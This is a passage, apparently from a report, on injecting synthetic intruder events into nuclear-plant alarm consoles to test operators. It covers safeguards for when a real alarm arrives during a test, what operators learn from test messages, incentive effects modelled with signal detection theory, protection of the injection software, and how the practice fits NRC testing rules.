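The injection software should have no control over the operator's call to the guards. If the message revealing the test is late or never appears, the operator calls as usual, and the controller tells the guards it was a test. A needless trip by the guards does far less harm than a call that never gets through. Reactor operators have to notify the police of threats under their site's procedures, so the controller must also end the test before anyone calls the police.

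Operators may still get into the habit of waiting for the message. The site can check for this by staging intrusions, with a real person at the fence and no message, and timing the gap between declaration and call. If the gap grows by a few seconds after the programme begins, operators have probably started to wait.

### Restoring the view, standing down and recording

Once the operator has decided, the software removes the figure and plays the true recording of the zone for the same 15 seconds, with the live picture beside it. The operator then confirms that the zone is empty. If guards are already moving, this check has to come before the order to stand down. It keeps the guards out for perhaps half a minute longer, but without it they might be called back from a fence that someone is actually climbing.

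The event also needs a time limit, such as 60 seconds, after which the software reveals that it was synthetic and restores the view, even if the operator has done nothing. Some operators would have recognised the intruder a few seconds later. The site should record timeouts separately from alarms that operators wrongly cleared, because slowness and misjudgement call for different training.

The current reactor rules in the eCFR require the plant to record the cause and outcome of every alarm, and the operators in both alarm stations must know how each one ended. A synthetic alarm therefore goes into the log with "test" as its cause and the operator's judgement in a separate field. The operator in the other station also needs to hear when the test is over.

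A record of misses is useful only if someone has to act on it. In 2019 GAO examined a process that TSA had set up four years earlier to fix weaknesses found in its covert tests. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses that inspectors had submitted. It took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible for some of them, and it had set no deadlines for the steps toward resolving them. An alarm station should assign each problem that the injected events reveal, such as a zone where operators keep missing intruders after dark, to a named person with a due date.

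### A real alarm during a synthetic one

The software can avoid starting a test while a real alarm is open, but it can't know whether one will arrive a few seconds later. If real alarms come at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during an event of length t is

P = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

The next table assumes an eight-hour shift and an event that takes the operator 75 seconds, including checking the true recording. Nearly all the real alarms will be nuisance alarms, but nobody knows that until the operator has assessed them.

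| Real alarms per shift | Chance of one during an event | Coincidences a year, at one event per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 14 |
| 34 | 8.5% | 93 |
| 200 | 41% | about 440 |

These figures are rough because real alarms come in clusters, but a busy station will often have a real alarm during an injection. Most of these alarms will be elsewhere on the site, and the danger is a real alarm in the same zone as the injected one.

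If a real person sets off the north fence sensor 20 seconds after the synthetic figure appears, the console may treat the new signal as part of the alarm that is already open. The operator would then declare an intrusion, see the message that the alarm was a test, and wrongly conclude that nobody is there.

A real alarm must always take priority over a test. The injection software should receive a copy of the raw sensor signals before the alarm filter processes them. Any real signal from the test's zone or a neighbouring one ends the test immediately, even if the filter would have suppressed it, since the filter could be wrong. A real alarm from anywhere else ends the test when it reaches the console. The console then removes the synthetic event, sounds the real alarm as a new one and names the zone it came from. The test should also end automatically if a camera fails or the injection software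 loses contact with the console.

Events injected before the filter need another safeguard. A filter that combines several sensors could join a real person's movements to a synthetic track, or classify the real person differently because of it. The site should therefore run two copies of the filter. One processes only real signals, and its alarms always reach the console. The other processes the real and synthetic signals together, and the console receives only the alarms that the synthetic ones caused. This takes a second computer, but a test then can't change how the first copy handles a real intruder.

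At the station with 200 alarms per shift, these rules would cut short about 41 percent of injected events, and the completed ones would come disproportionately from calm periods. The station should report the number of interrupted events but not count them as hits or misses. It will learn less about how operators perform when busy, but that loss is worth accepting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to identify real intrusions correctly even when many alarms arrive in a short time, so a test should not add to the queue.

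### What operators learn from the messages

Buser and colleagues note that immediate messages can motivate screeners. But a message that a bag contains no TIP image might also lead a screener to assume the bag is safe.

Alarm operators could draw the same conclusion from silence. Take an operator who works 180 shifts a year, with one synthetic intrusion and 34 nuisance alarms per shift. If this operator recognises 85 percent of the intrusions and wrongly declares 5 percent of the nuisance alarms to be intrusions, the year will look like this:

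| After the operator declares an intrusion | Times a year | What was at the fence |
|---|---|---|
| A test message appears | 153 | Nobody |
| No message appears | 306 | An animal, the wind or another harmless cause |

In the operator's experience, every convincing intruder turns out to be synthetic, and every alarm without a message turns out to be harmless. When a real intruder appears and no message follows, the operator may doubt what they saw just when they should be calling the guards.

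The console can make this a little less likely by showing nothing when an alarm is not a test, whereas TIP software reports that there was no fictional item. The test message should also refer only to the synthetic figure, because an operator might take "no threat" as a statement about the whole zone.

Only covert tests with real people at the fence can properly correct the lesson that an alarm without a message is harmless. In these tests, the operator declares an intrusion, no message appears, and the guards find someone there. If a station with 20 operators holds two covert tests a month, each operator will experience about one a year, compared with 306 harmless alarms that also came without a message. The site should therefore tell all its operators about every covert test afterwards, so that each hears of 24 a year. At airports, TSA inspectors likewise discussed the results with local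 managers and officers after testing.

Covert tests are more dangerous at a nuclear plant than at an airport checkpoint, because the guards are armed and trained to use deadly force. The alarm operator can be unaware of the test, but whoever commands the guards has to know about it and be able to hold them back.

If operators are told immediately when they miss an injected event, they may assume that they cleared an alarm correctly whenever no message appears. However, no message would appear if they had missed a real intruder either. Delaying the messages until the end of the shift would avoid this problem, but immediate messages are safer because operators need to know straight away that a clip was altered so they can check the true recording.

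### Consequences for staff

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes two years of fieldwork at an Italian international airport where public and private organisations shared responsibility for security. A change to the airport's TIP system had side effects that nobody had intended or foreseen, and Bassetti argues that such effects can increase workers' resistance.

Bassetti studied a single airport, but many nuclear plants also divide responsibility by hiring guards through contractors. If the plant pays the contractor according to synthetic-event scores, much as some airports reward screeners for TIP results, the contractor has a reason to coach operators on the events. Operators who face penalties have a reason to warn each other about a figure in a red jacket they recognise from earlier tests. These warnings would inflate their scores and could also delay a real response,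 because an operator who mistakes a real person in a red jacket for a test may respond slowly.

Penalties could also lead operators to report almost everything. In signal detection theory, the criterion c that minimises an operator's total expected cost is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[(N / S) × (C<sub>F</sub> / C<sub>M</sub>)]

N/S is the number of harmless alarms per intrusion, C<sub>F</sub> is the penalty to the operator for a false alarm, and C<sub>M</sub> is the penalty for a miss. For example, an operator with a d′ of 2 might work at a station with 34 harmless alarms and one synthetic intrusion per shift.

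| How the operator weighs a miss | Intrusions recognised | Harmless alarms declared intrusions | Needless calls per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 65% | 5% | about 2 |
| 100 times as bad | 94% | 32% | about 11 |

An operator who loses a bonus for each miss and nothing for a false alarm may move towards the criterion in the second row. The hit rate would then look excellent, although the operator had become no better at recognising intruders and the guards were going out 11 times a shift. Real people don't calculate their criterion, but the incentive still encourages them to raise more alarms. Missing a real attack may well be more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The site should decide deliberately how many needless calls it will accept, rather than let the number result from a bonus scheme.

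Retraining carries less risk if operators experience it as practice. A site could offer extra practice after a run of misses and take formal action only on the basis of a long record that includes false alarms and staged intrusions. It should explain these rules before the first event. After each disclosure, operators should be able to report that the event looked artificial, and why, without affecting their score. These reports help the designers fix the library and give operators something better to do with what they noticed than tell colleagues.

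### Protecting the injection function

Software that can put a false intruder on the console is a security risk. Someone who misused it could distract operators or make a real intrusion look like a test. In 2014, security researchers reported weaknesses in the TIP function of a baggage scanner.

The most important protection is to limit what the injection function can do. It should be able to add a synthetic event but never delete, delay or relabel a real alarm, and staff should be able to disconnect it without affecting the rest of the console.

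No single person should control the whole process. One person can prepare the events, another can authorise them and a third can check the log, while the alarm operators have access to none of it. Rules already apply this principle to other equipment. Under the reactor rules, an operator in one alarm station can't change the status of a detection point without the agreement of the operator in the other. The eCFR's *§ 73.46 Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, which covers sites with the most sensitive nuclear material, requires at least two people to make repairs together and the security organisation to test the equipment afterwards. A site could handle every change to the injection software the same way, including a final check that a real alarm still interrupts a test.

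Each authorisation and each event should carry a digital signature, a code that shows whose key signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. If a test message appears without a matching signed authorisation, the site should treat the alarm as real and suspect tampering. At LIGO, a missing record briefly made an old injection look like a discovery. In an alarm station, it would be worse for staff to dismiss a real intrusion as a test that somebody forgot to log.

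Someone outside the programme should also compare the signed authorisations with the events that ran. For the most sensitive sites, the eCFR requires people independent of the security programme to review it at least every 12 months and report to the plant manager and to someone higher in the company. That review could cover the injection log. Reactor operators probably shouldn't rely on government inspectors to make this comparison, because in April 2026 the Commission approved a new approach to plant security inspections that needs about half the previous resources, according to the NRC (2026).

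### Injection among the required tests

US rules on testing alarms depend on what the site holds. Sites with the most sensitive material must test each intrusion alarm at the beginning and end of any period of use, and at least every seven days if it runs continuously. For sites with other radioactive material, NRC's *§ 37.51 Maintenance and testing* requires tests as often as the manufacturer suggests, or at least once a year if there is no suggested interval.

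The NRC's proposed changes to its rules for reactors would require each plant to test its security equipment at intervals set in its own procedures. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each member of a shift would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The list of alarm-station duties would no longer include assessing and recording every alarm, or the ban on activities that interfere with operators, but operators still could not have other duties that interfere with handling alarms. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

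The NRC argues that plants' mature training programmes keep guards' skills up, and that performance standards can replace many detailed instructions. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the proposed changes would let owners "dramatically weaken" the protection of their plants. Whichever is right, a plant that injects synthetic events should keep recording every alarm, because it needs a complete record to tell tests from real alarms afterwards.

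Internationally, the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on physical protection call for regular evaluations that include performance tests and cover how promptly guards respond.

Synthetic events can't satisfy any of these requirements on their own. An alarm injected at the console doesn't test the fence sensor, because it would appear even if the sensor were unplugged. It also gives the guards no practice, since they stay at their posts, so it can't make up for fewer drills.

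A routine physical test, such as a technician walking up to the fence every Tuesday morning, shows that the sensor works, but an operator who expects the alarm learns little from it. The NRC's 2023 draft guide on perimeter alarms lists security staff's ability to assess alarms in time among the factors that determine whether a system is effective. Synthetic events can test that ability at night and at weekends, and far more often than a site could send someone to the fence.

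The eCFR requires at least two security staff to use cameras or other remote means to assess alarms from unoccupied vaults that hold certain highly sensitive materials. A synthetic event there would have to appear to both of them, and the site should score them as a pair, because it can't tell which one would have recognised the intruder without the other.

A site could also use some of the physical tests it already has to do as covert tests of its alarm operators. A site with 20 alarm zones that tests each one weekly sets off real sensors 1,040 times a year. If it didn't warn the operators about one test in 20, it would have 52 covert tests a year, more than twice the 24 it would get from two a month. The technicians would have to wear ordinary clothes and vary their routes, and the guards' commander would need to know about each test in advance.
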